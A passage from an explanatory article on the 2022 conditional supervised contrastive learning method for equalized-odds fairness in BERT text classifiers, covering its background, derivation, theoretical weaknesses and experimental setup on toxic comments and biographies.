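# Conditional supervised contrastive learning for fair text classification (Chi, Shand, Yu, Chang, Zhao and Tian, 2022)

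## The problem before 2022: equal error rates and how researchers tried to get them

Conditional supervised contrastive learning is a method for training text classifiers so that their error rates are similar across demographic groups. Jianfeng Chi, William Shand, Yaodong Yu, Kai-Wei Chang, Han Zhao and Yuan Tian proposed it and tested it on BERT, a language model from Google. Their paper, *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, appeared in 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. Zhao, of the University of Illinois, works on trustworthy machine learning, algorithmic fairness and transfer learning, and had already co-written several of the results that the method builds on.

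### The two mistakes of a toxicity filter

A news site that automatically hides toxic comments can make two kinds of mistakes. It may hide a harmless comment (a false positive), which silences the commenter for no good reason. Or it may leave an abusive comment up (a false negative), and the people it targets have to read it. Chi and colleagues used this example to motivate their work because both mistakes can affect some groups more than others.

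Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman" or "gay". Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, attributed this to the training data, where those words often appear in abuse. People who mention their own identity may therefore have harmless comments blocked. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compared the first version of the classifier with a later one, partly on 77,000 template sentences built around 50 identity terms. The later version reduced this bias but did not eliminate it. The identity terms mostly raised the scores of harmless sentences and rarely lowered those of toxic ones.

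Researchers call the group label a sensitive attribute, written A. Here A records whether a comment mentions a particular identity; in other tasks it might be the gender of the person a text describes. Y is the true label (toxic or harmless), and Ŷ is the prediction. In modern text classifiers, an encoder such as BERT turns the text X into a long list of numbers, the representation Z, and a much smaller classifier turns Z into Ŷ.

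Leaving A out of the input does not solve the problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features usually reveal the attribute. Text is an especially bad case because vocabulary and dialect carry a lot of demographic information.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A. For a filter, that means flagging the same share of comments in every group. Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires Ŷ to be independent of A once Y is known:

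Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1 (toxic), the equation requires equal true positive rates, so the filter catches the same fraction of toxic comments in each group. For y = 0 (not toxic), it requires equal false positive rates, so the filter wrongly flags the same fraction of harmless comments in each group.

A filter can meet one of the two criteria and fail the other when the groups have different shares of toxic comments. Suppose a site has 1,000 comments that mention a particular identity, of which 350 are toxic, and 1,000 that do not, of which 200 are toxic. The shares of toxic comments, called base rates, are 35% and 20%. Three possible filters behave as follows.

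| Filter | Comments | Toxic ones caught | Harmless ones flagged | Share flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | With identity mention | 350 of 350 | 0 of 650 | 35% | 0% |
| Perfect | Without | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 20% | 0% |
| Equal flagging | With identity mention | 275 of 350 | 0 of 650 | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Equal flagging | Without | 200 of 200 | 75 of 800 | 27.5% | 7.5% |
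| Imperfect, equal odds | With identity mention | 280 of 350 | 65 of 650 | 34.5% | 13.5% |
| Imperfect, equal odds | Without | 160 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 24% | 12% |

The perfect filter satisfies equalized odds because it flags every toxic comment and no harmless ones in both groups. It violates demographic parity because it flags 35% of comments in one group and 20% in the other. To reach parity, the second filter has to let 75 toxic comments through in the first group and flag 75 harmless ones in the other.

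Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under exact demographic parity, any filter's error rates on the two groups sum to at least the difference in base rates, which is 0.15 here. Within each group, the error rate is at least the difference between the share the filter flags and the share that is truly toxic, because only mistakes can make those shares differ. If the filter flags the same share p of both groups, the two error rates sum to at least |0.35 − p| + |0.20 − p|, which is at least 0.15 by the triangle inequality. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 7.5% or more. The second filter in the table reaches this minimum total of 0.15.

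The theorem gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If one group is a small minority, a filter can satisfy parity and have a low overall error rate while making most of its errors on that group. Approximate parity lowers the bound on the errors but doesn't remove it, and the bound falls further as the two groups' representations differ more.

Hardt and colleagues' second objection to demographic parity was that a lender could satisfy it and still treat people badly. The lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted both groups at the same rate.

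Equalized odds also has drawbacks. The third filter meets the criterion exactly, catching 80% of toxic comments and flagging 10% of harmless ones in both groups. Yet about 19% of the comments it removes from the first group are harmless, against 33% in the second. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem of Chouldechova's that makes some such mismatch unavoidable. When base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can equalize both the error rates and the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The criterion also assumes that the labels Y are correct. If the people who labeled the comments judged one group more harshly, a filter that reproduces their labels perfectly will still satisfy equalized odds.

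### Why the representation became the target

Hardt and colleagues got equalized odds by post-processing a finished model's outputs. Their procedure applies a different, possibly randomized, decision rule to each group's predictions, chosen to equalize the odds with the smallest loss of accuracy. It has the advantage of leaving training unchanged, but it needs the value of A for every new case. Chi and colleagues assumed that A is available during training but not afterwards, which rules this method out. The assumption is natural when A is an author's race or gender. It is less clearly needed when A is whether a comment mentions an identity, since a list of words would recover much of that information.

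Without A at prediction time, the fairness has to come from training, and one option is to build it into Z. Suppose Z is independent of A given Y. The vectors of toxic comments then have the same distribution in both groups, and so do the vectors of harmless comments. The small classifier has only Z to go on, so its output cannot contain more information about the group than Z does. This is the data-processing inequality, which in this setting reads

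I(Ŷ; A | Y) ≤ I(Z; A | Y).

The quantity on the right is the conditional mutual information between the representation and the group, which measures how much Z reveals about A when the true label is known. If it is zero, the left side is also zero, which means the classifier satisfies equalized odds. This holds for every classifier placed on top of the encoder. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a representation can contain information about the group that the classifier doesn't use.

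### Adversarial training and null-space projection

By 2022 there were two established ways of stripping a group label out of text representations. Adversarial training does it while the encoder is still learning. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe a version with three networks:

1. The encoder turns a text into a vector.
2. A classifier predicts the task label from the vector, and an adversary predicts the group from the same vector.
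3. Training adjusts the classifier and the adversary so that each gets better at its own prediction.
4. The encoder receives the classifier's error signal as usual and the adversary's with its sign flipped, so its updates help the classifier and hurt the adversary.

Adversarial training aims to reduce the adversary's accuracy to chance, but reaching that point is weak evidence that the group information is gone. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment on predicting the sentiment of tweets, the attribute was race, which they inferred from dialect. The adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design to recover race from the vectors. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure was 64.5%, so the training had removed some of this recoverable group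 information, which researchers call leakage, but much of it remained. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once all reduced leakage somewhat, but none eliminated it.

Standard adversarial training is also poorly suited to equalized odds, because it pushes Z toward independence from A, which promotes demographic parity instead. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020), Zhao, Coston and colleagues used two adversaries, one for examples with Y = 0 and one for examples with Y = 1. Each is trained to distinguish the groups within a single true label. They proved that if the two groups' representations match exactly within each label, every classifier built on them satisfies equalized odds. They also proved that such a classifier's gap in flagging rates never exceeds the difference in base rates. In the table, the third filter's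 gap is 10.5 points, within the limit of 15.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the task loss, replacing ordinary error with the balanced error rate, which is the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. This makes a rare label count as much as a common one. They wanted to bring the groups' overall error rates together as well, since equalized odds alone does not do that (in the table, the overall error rates are 13.5% and 12%).

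Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two standard tabular datasets. In Adult, a set of US census records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000. The other methods left a gap of around 0.12 between men's and women's error rates, while theirs brought it almost to zero at its strongest fairness setting. Accuracy fell noticeably, which they attributed to the scarcity of high earners in the data. On COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' records with nearly evenly split labels, their method lost the least accuracy of those compared. The conditional idea therefore worked, but the loss of accuracy depended on the data, and the method still relied on adversaries.

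Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, dispenses with the contest. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, start from an encoder that has finished training and clean up its vectors:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the vectors. Its weights pick out a direction along which the groups differ.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's null space, which means deleting the component along that direction. The classifier is now useless.
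3. Train a new linear classifier on what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority group.
4. Retrain the final task layer on the cleaned vectors.

Each round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a deeper final layer might still use information about the attribute that a linear one cannot. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

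Ravfogel and colleagues warned that their notion of fairness is not generally equivalent to equalized odds. Biographies might reveal nothing about gender across the whole dataset but still reveal it among nurses. Like Zhao, they address this by working within classes. In each round, they train the linear classifier on examples from one randomly chosen task class, so that information about the protected attribute is removed within that class.

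### Contrastive learning and the missing criterion

Contrastive learning shapes the representation by comparing examples with one another. Training takes one example, the anchor, together with a positive example that should end up near it and several negative examples that should end up further away. In the basic form the positive is an altered copy of the anchor, called a view, and the negatives are other examples drawn at random. A common loss, InfoNCE, rewards the encoder for raising the fraction

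exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)],

where s⁺ is the similarity between the anchor's vector and the positive's, each s⁻ is the similarity to a negative, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count. With similarities of 0.9 to the positive and 0.5 to a single negative, and τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.69. Training pushes it toward 1. In the supervised variant the task labels decide the pairs: examples with the same label are positives, and those with different labels are negatives.

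The choice of negatives determines which features are useful for the encoder to represent. If the anchor comes from a woman's record and most negatives come from men's, encoding gender is an easy way to tell the positive from the negatives. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, including Zhao, 2021) removed this shortcut by drawing the anchor, the positive and all the negatives from the same group. Gender is then constant across the comparison, so encoding it doesn't help, and the method needs no adversary.

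Tsai and colleagues first tried conditional contrastive learning on recorded speech, to remove information about the speaker's identity. Accuracy at identifying the speaker fell from 93.4% to 71.2%, while accuracy at recognizing speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%. Since there were 251 speakers, 71.2% means that much of the information about identity remained. On the Adult data, the difference between men's and women's predicted outcomes shrank from 0.23 with ordinary InfoNCE to 0.06, and prediction also improved. Two earlier methods that conditioned on gender without contrastive learning reached 0.07 and 0.08. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the conditioning, and the contrastive loss mainly offers a simpler way to do it.

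If a group is small, drawing every example from it may leave too few negatives. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (Tsai, Li and colleagues, 2022), which Zhao also co-wrote, instead uses all the data and gives more weight to examples whose attribute values are similar to the anchor's. For an anchor aged 80, people between 70 and 90 would count most.

Both fair methods formed their groups by holding A fixed and ignoring the task label Y. The 2021 experiments used demographic parity as the measure of success, which a perfect classifier cannot satisfy when base rates differ. Shen, Han and colleagues (2021) had applied contrastive losses to text in *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations*, but they argued for them from intuition. Park and colleagues (2022) worked on images of faces in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, at about the same time as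 Chi's group. As far as Chi and colleagues knew, nobody had yet derived a contrastive method from equalized odds and tested it on text.

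## How the method is derived and what its two losses do

Chi and colleagues wanted an encoder for which I(Z; A | Y) is close to zero, but this is hard to compute for the long vectors that BERT produces. Using views, the altered copies of texts that contrastive learning uses, they rewrote it as a difference between two quantities. They matched each quantity with a contrastive loss, one to minimize the first and one to maximize the second.

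### Lemma 3.1

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that a further fact brings:

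I(Z; A | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | A, Y).

If knowing the group doesn't make a text's vector easier to guess, the drop is zero. The measure is symmetric, so knowing the vector then doesn't make the group easier to guess either.

Let X′ be a view of the text X, and let Z′ be its vector. Assumption 3.1 in the paper is that

H(Z | Z′, Y) ≤ ε

for some small positive ε. Someone who knows the label and the view's vector can then almost work out the original's vector. Under this assumption, Lemma 3.1 puts I(Z; A | Y) within ε of the difference

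I(Z′; Z | Y) − I(Z′; Z | A, Y).

The proof takes three steps:

1. Write both terms as entropies. The first is H(Z | Y) − H(Z | Z′, Y), and the second is H(Z | A, Y) − H(Z | Z′, A, Y).
2. Subtract. Since H(Z | Y) − H(Z | A, Y) is I(Z; A | Y), the difference equals I(Z; A | Y) − [H(Z | Z′, Y) − H(Z | Z′, A, Y)].
3. Bound the bracket. Knowing A as well can't increase the average uncertainty, so the bracket is at least 0. Entropy can't be negative, so the bracket is at most H(Z | Z′, Y), which is at most ε.

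The difference therefore never exceeds the true leakage and falls short of it by at most ε. This is slightly stronger than the published lemma, which allows an error of ε in either direction. To reduce the leakage, training should lower I(Z′; Z | Y) and raise I(Z′; Z | A, Y).

A small example, not from the paper, has a single class with two equally large groups, and Z can only be in one of two positions, left or right. A view always has the same position as its original, so ε = 0. At first, 90% of one group is on the left and 90% of the other is on the right. The class as a whole is split evenly, so its entropy is 1 bit, while the entropy within each group is 0.469 bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.531 bits.

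| Arrangement of the class | Bits the views share, given the label | Bits the views share, given label and group | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups split 90/10 and 10/90 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Both groups split 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything at one point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four positions, two for each group | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two ways to remove the leakage are to mix the groups completely and to collapse the whole class to one point. Raising I(Z′; Z | A, Y) is not enough by itself, because the method also has to keep the vectors of each class together. In the last row, each group is well spread out, but the groups share no positions, so the vector reveals the group with certainty.

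### From two bounds to two losses

Neither term of the difference is easy to compute, so Chi and colleagues bounded each one. Proposition 3.1 gives an upper bound on the term that should fall:

I(Z′; Z | Y) ≤ −E[log p(z′ | z, y)].

Here z′ and z are drawn independently from the same class, so they usually belong to different texts. The proof starts from I(Z′; Z | Y) = H(Z′ | Y) − H(Z′ | Z, Y) and drops the subtracted entropy, which can only make the result larger. It then applies Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The bound is low when any text in a class could plausibly have produced any view in that class.

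Chi and colleagues then assumed that p(z′ | z, y) is proportional to the similarity of the two vectors. Lowering the bound now means making all texts with the same label similar, which is what the existing supervised contrastive loss does. For a batch of N texts with one view of each, so 2N items in all, the loss is

L_sup = −Σᵢ 1/(N_yᵢ − 1) · Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ].

The index j runs over the other items with the same label as item i, and k runs over all other items in the batch. N_yᵢ is the number of items with that label, and τ is the temperature.

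Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the term that should rise, I(Z′; Z | A, Y). Mutual information measures how different real pairs (a text and its own view) are from shuffled pairs. If a scoring rule can pick a view's true partner out of N candidates, the two kinds of pair must differ, and the rule's success gives a minimum for how much. The proof adapts the one that Tsai and colleagues used in 2021 for comparisons within a group. Here all the candidates share both the group and the task label. The corresponding loss is

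L_CS-InfoNCE = −Σᵢ 1/(N_aᵢ,yᵢ − 1) · log [ exp(zᵢ·zᵢ′/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ],

where zᵢ′ is the vector of the other view of the same text, and k now runs only over other items that share both the label and the group of item i. N_aᵢ,yᵢ counts the items in that combination, or cell.

The factor in front gives large and small cells roughly equal total weight in the loss, because a cell with n items contributes n terms, each divided by n − 1. The expectation in Proposition 3.2 instead weights each cell by how common it is. The equal weighting probably helps minority groups, as long as the batch contains more than one of their texts.

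### What happens to each kind of pair

The two losses act in the same direction on some pairs of items and in opposite directions on others. For a rough numerical example, take a batch with two labels, two groups and two texts for each combination of label and group, plus one view of each text. Suppose training has just begun and all the vectors are equally similar. The table shows the rate at which each loss falls as one pair's similarity score rises. A positive rate means the loss pulls the pair together, and a negative rate means it pushes the pair apart.

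| Pair | L_sup | L_CS-InfoNCE | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views of one text | together, +0.08 | together, +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Same label, same group | together, +0.08 | apart, −0.11 | −0.03 |
| Same label, different group | together, +0.08 | no effect | +0.08 |
| Different label | apart, −0.07 | no effect | −0.07 |

L_sup alone pulls a toxic comment that mentions a particular identity equally toward every other toxic comment. Adding L_CS-InfoNCE cancels the pull toward comments from its own group and leaves the pull toward the other group unchanged. If the two groups start as separate clumps within the class, each clump spreads out while L_sup keeps the class together, so the clumps spread into each other. This mixing is an indirect effect of counteracting the pull within each group, since neither loss explicitly rewards it.

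The weight on L_CS-InfoNCE is λ. In this example, the forces on pairs from the same cell cancel when λ is about 0.7. At λ = 5, the push between two texts with the same label and group is about seven times the push between texts with different labels, which could damage the classes. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, found a related danger in a similar pair of losses, which Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) had designed in *Perfectly Balanced* to stop classes from collapsing. That version compares items within a class and ignores groups. Lee and colleagues showed that minimizing the within-class term by itself can leave items of the same class further apart than items of different classes. L_sup counteracts this, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two losses.

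Chi and colleagues combined the losses in two ways. The two-stage version trains the encoder on

L_sup + λ · L_CS-InfoNCE,

then freezes it and trains a small classifier on its vectors with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The one-stage version trains the encoder and the classifier together on

(1 − γ) · L_CE + γ · L_sup + λ · L_CS-InfoNCE,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the task training is contrastive. With λ = 0, the two-stage version is ordinary supervised contrastive learning. Chi, Shand and colleagues (2022), in *CSCL4FTC*, the code repository for the paper, give sample commands with λ = 1 and a temperature of 2.0 for both versions, using γ = 0.3 in the one-stage run.

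Both versions need the group label only to choose pairs during training, and neither adds an adversary or a projection layer to the model. Lemma 3.1 gives its two terms equal weight, so it does not justify setting λ to anything other than 1. In practice, λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and its effects have to be measured by experiment.

### Where the derivation is loose

The paper does not discuss the following weaknesses, but they emerge from working through its formulas.

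With two groups, I(Z; A | Y) can't exceed 1 bit, because a two-valued label carries at most 1 bit of information. Lemma 3.1 is therefore informative only if ε, which the paper calls a "small positive constant", is far below 1 bit. Chi and colleagues did not measure ε. If it were 0.5 bits, the leakage could still be as high as 0.5 bits, nearly as much as in the 90/10 example, even if training had brought the difference in the lemma to exactly zero.

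The proofs also treat Z as discrete. They drop terms on the grounds that entropies are never negative and log probabilities are never positive. Neither is guaranteed for BERT's vectors, which consist of real numbers. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, as *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) points out, and a probability density can be greater than 1. Z is technically discrete in a computer, which stores numbers with finite precision, but ε then includes the uncertainty about every stored digit of hundreds of coordinates. A small ε would require the view to determine the original's vector almost digit for digit.

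Even in the discrete case, meeting Assumption 3.1 tends to raise the upper bound in Proposition 3.1. The assumption requires views to identify their originals closely, while the bound is low only if every text in the class could have produced every view. In the earlier example of two positions with the groups fully mixed, if a view lands in the wrong position 1% of the time, ε is about 0.08 bits and both mutual information terms are 0.92 bits. The upper bound on the first term is 3.33 bits. Even if the lower bound on the second were perfect, the two bounds together would only show that the leakage is below about 2.5 bits, although it can't exceed 1 bit and is actually 0. At ε = 0 the upper bound is infinite. The propositions can be used to suggest a direction for training, but not to certify that a trained encoder is fair.

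L_sup also differs from this bound. The bound uses a conditional probability, which must sum to 1 over the views that a text could produce, whereas L_sup divides by a sum over the batch, which includes texts with other labels. This makes L_sup useful for classification because it separates the classes, but the bound does not require that separation. Chi and colleagues are therefore right to say only that minimizing L_sup "approximately" minimizes I(Z′; Z | Y).

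They also describe an ideal case in which L_sup = 0, each class collapses to a single point and L_CS-InfoNCE = 0. They are right about the collapse, but neither loss would be zero. In the batch above, each item has seven positives. The seven fractions inside the logarithms sum to at most 1, so they can't all be close to 1, and L_sup for each item is at least ln 7, or about 1.95. Graf, Hofer and colleagues proved in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) that, with balanced classes and a sufficiently flexible encoder, this loss is lowest when every class collapses to a point and the points are equally far apart, and that the minimum is above zero whenever an item has several positives.

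L_CS-InfoNCE isn't zero at the collapsed arrangement either. If a text's own view and the other texts in its cell are all at the same point, the view can only be picked out by guessing. Spreading the cell out would lower this loss, so the two losses conflict at the arrangement that, according to the paper, satisfies both. If L_sup reached its minimum, the collapsed classes would already satisfy equalized odds on the training data without a second loss. L_CS-InfoNCE is therefore useful only because real training stops short of full collapse, or because the collapse doesn't carry over to new texts.

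### Limits on estimating mutual information

Estimating mutual information from samples is difficult whatever the loss. McAllester and Stratos proved that if a method makes no assumptions about the data and produces a lower bound with high confidence from N samples, that bound will almost never exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the mutual information being estimated. InfoNCE has a lower ceiling of log N, because the best a model can do is always pick the right partner from N candidates. With four candidates the ceiling is 2 bits, but the true value is about 10 bits if a view's vector identifies its original among 1,000 equally likely texts from the same cell.

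In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) avoid mutual information, citing these limits and its sensitivity to small changes in the data. They instead use a measure from *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair and colleagues, 2019). This measure is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another.

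The limits are a bigger problem for the method than for its goal of reducing leakage. They apply to large values, and with two groups the leakage is at most 1 bit. But Lemma 3.1 rewrites this small quantity as the difference between two that may be much larger, which introduces a difficulty the original problem did not have. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) estimates conditional mutual information more directly, from the classifier's predicted probabilities in each batch. This estimate covers only one classifier's predictions, whereas a fair representation would limit leakage from every classifier built on it.

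Mutual information can still be hard to estimate reliably, even with better estimators. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that neural estimators can be reliable when a few underlying dimensions account for the dependence. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared several families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. Training can still work without an accurate estimate, because its updates only need to move the encoder in the right direction, but experiments are needed to check whether they do.

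### Small cells, and a loss that avoids them

L_CS-InfoNCE has a more practical problem when there are many labels. If a batch contains only one text with a given label and group, the only other item in its cell is its own view. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 1, so the loss is 0 and the encoder learns nothing from that comparison.

For toxic comments there are only four cells, so this should be rare. The biography task has 28 occupations and two genders, which makes 56 cells, and Chi and colleagues tried batch sizes from 32 to 256. If all the cells were equally common, about 57% of the texts in a batch of 32 would have no companion, compared with 32% in a batch of 64 and 1% in a batch of 256. Real occupations differ greatly in size, so texts in the rarest combinations would lack companions more often. These are often the combinations where fairness is the concern, such as women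 in a mostly male occupation. Chi and colleagues expected a shortage of negatives if the method were extended to intersecting attributes, such as race and gender together. They suggested a memory bank, which keeps vectors from earlier batches for comparison. This might also help with the 56 cells in the biography task.

The image method of Park and colleagues does not depend on these comparisons. Their loss also pulls together all items with the same label, but its denominator contains only items with a different label and the same group:

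−Σᵢ 1/|Pᵢ| · Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ],

where p runs over Pᵢ, the other items with the label of item i, and k runs over items with a different label from the same group. The loss never pushes apart two items of the same class. It discourages the encoder from representing the group in another way. If the encoder represents gender, a woman's photo becomes more similar to its negatives, which all show women, and less similar to the positives that show men. Both changes raise the loss.

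Park and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized dataset where each label is tied to a different group, the ordinary L_sup can reward the encoder for representing the group. If the groups have different base rates, L_sup may therefore reduce fairness, an effect L_CS-InfoNCE is meant to counteract.

Park and colleagues trained models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, to predict whether annotators had labeled a face attractive, with gender as the sensitive attribute. With ordinary supervised contrastive learning, men's and women's rates differed by an average of 30.5 percentage points, and accuracy was 80.5%. Their loss reduced the difference to 11.5 points, with an accuracy of 79.1%. A version that weights each combination of label and group equally reduced it to 6.5 points, with the same accuracy.

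Chi and colleagues wrote that their theory could also explain why Park and colleagues' method works. It explains part of why, since both methods draw together texts or images that share a label but not a group. But under Lemma 3.1, the items within each cell should also be spread out, which Park and colleagues never do. The lemma also doesn't cover their main idea, which is to take negatives from the same group and a different class. Their results suggest that pushing same-cell items apart is only one way to make a contrastive encoder fairer.

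## The 2022 experiments on toxic comments and biographies

Chi and colleagues tested their two losses on one task with two labels and another with 28. Both datasets have peculiarities that affect what the results mean.

### Comments that mention a race

The first dataset, Jigsaw, contains comments from online forums. Its creators described it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Crowd workers rated about 1.8 million comments for toxicity and labeled 450,000 of them with the identities they mention. To label race, the workers answered "What races or ethnicities are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. The sensitive attribute is therefore the identity a comment mentions, which may not be the writer's own. A classifier could have equal error rates across the mentioned identities and still be unfair to Black commenters, for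 example by mistaking features of African-American English for abuse.

Chi and colleagues used the 42,906 comments with a race or ethnicity label. About 38% mention a Black identity, and the rest form the comparison group. A comment counted as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. By this measure, 28% of the 42,906 comments were toxic, compared with 8% of the full collection.

The comparison group appears to consist of comments about other races, so the experiment covers only part of the problem of filters that block people for mentioning who they are. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on comments from the same source. One of their trained models wrongly flagged about 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people and 27% of those that mention white people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. If Chi and colleagues'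 models behaved similarly, their experiment could not detect the largest differences, which were between comments about race and comments about other subjects.

Chi and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in dividing the data into training and test sets. In the test set, about 32% of the comments that mention a Black identity are toxic, compared with about 27% of the others, by a rough calculation from the published counts. Because these base rates are close, demographic parity and equalized odds conflict only slightly, so Jigsaw is a mild test of a method designed for equalized odds.

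### Biographies without names or pronouns

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the second dataset for *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The classifier uses only the rest of the biography to predict which of 28 occupations the person has. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns, so the dataset has only two genders. The number of biographies per occupation ranges from 1,406 for rappers to 118,400 for professors.

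Chi and colleagues used a slightly smaller version of the dataset, with 393,423 biographies, that Ravfogel and colleagues had assembled after some of the web pages disappeared. The classifier's input omitted names and pronouns, but the remaining words still carry information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that even then, the more women an occupation had, the better their classifiers identified the occupation of its women relative to its men. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for three kinds of classifier, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 when names and pronouns were included.

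Such errors make existing imbalances worse. Suppose women are 20% of surgeons, and a recruiter's software recognizes 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones. Women then make up only 16% of the surgeons it finds.

| | Jigsaw | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Toxic or not | One of 28 occupations |
| Groups | Black identity mentioned (38.3%) or not (61.7%) | Women (46.3%) and men (53.7%) |
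| Training texts | 25,954 | 255,710 |
| Validation texts | 4,390 | 39,369 |
| Test texts | 12,562 | 98,344 |

### The equalized odds gap

To measure unfairness, Chi and colleagues added up how far each group's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) lie from the overall rates:

gap = Σₐ |TPRₐ − TPR| + Σₐ |FPRₐ − FPR|.

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) had used the same score in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, which Kai-Wei Chang also co-wrote. In an invented example, a filter catches 80% of toxic comments in one group and 70% in the other, and it wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments in the first group and 10% in the second. If both groups have the same number of toxic comments and the same number of harmless ones, the overall rates are 75% and 15%. The true positive part is |0.80 − 0.75| + |0.70 − 0.75| = 0.10, the false positive part is also 0.10, and the gap is their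 sum, 0.20. With only two groups, each part equals the difference between the group rates, because the overall rate always lies between them.

For the biographies, Chi and colleagues calculated a gap for each of the 28 occupations and added them up. An average gap of 0.05 per occupation therefore gives a total of 1.4, while a gap of 0.05 on Jigsaw gives a score of 0.05, so the two datasets' gaps can't be meaningfully compared.

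The sum also gives rappers as much weight as professors, although the test set contains only about 350 rappers. If a tenth of them were women, one more mistake would change the true positive rate for female rappers by almost three percentage points. Because the formula uses absolute values, these random errors can't cancel out across occupations, so even a fair classifier would have a gap above zero.

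A poor classifier can still have a low gap. Pruksachatkun and colleagues warned that a model with a true positive rate of zero in every group has no gap in true positive rates. Chi and colleagues therefore reported the gap alongside the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged comments that are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic comments that are flagged). F1 is high only if both are high. A classifier that flagged every comment in the Jigsaw test set would have a gap of zero and an F1 of about 0.45 for the toxic class.

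The gap also depends on the cutoff for calling a comment toxic. Jigsaw's researchers criticized such measures in 2019 because a model can look fair at one cutoff and unfair at another. A site that made its filter stricter or more lenient would need to measure the gap again.

### Training and the competing methods

The encoder was bert-base-uncased, the lowercase version of the smaller of the two original BERT models, followed by a two-layer classifier. Chi and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

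They created the altered copies of each text in four ways:

- Easy data augmentation replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random.
- Back translation turns the text into German and back into English.
- A language model, RoBERTa, inserts words that fit the context.
- RoBERTa replaces words with others that fit the context.

They searched over these alterations, four temperatures (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2) and four batch sizes (32, 64, 128 and 256), which makes 64 combinations for two-stage training. For one-stage training, they also searched over four values of γ. They chose the combination with the best classification performance and then varied only λ, the weight on L_CS-InfoNCE. Since large batches of text don't fit in an ordinary graphics card's memory, they used gradient caching, which processes a batch in smaller pieces.

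Chi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary cross-entropy training and three methods for reducing bias: INLP, adversarial training, and a variant of adversarial training by Han, Baldwin and Cohn, in which three adversaries were encouraged to detect different traces of the group. They adapted all three bias-reduction methods to equalized odds by applying them within each task label, as Zhao's and Ravfogel's teams had done.

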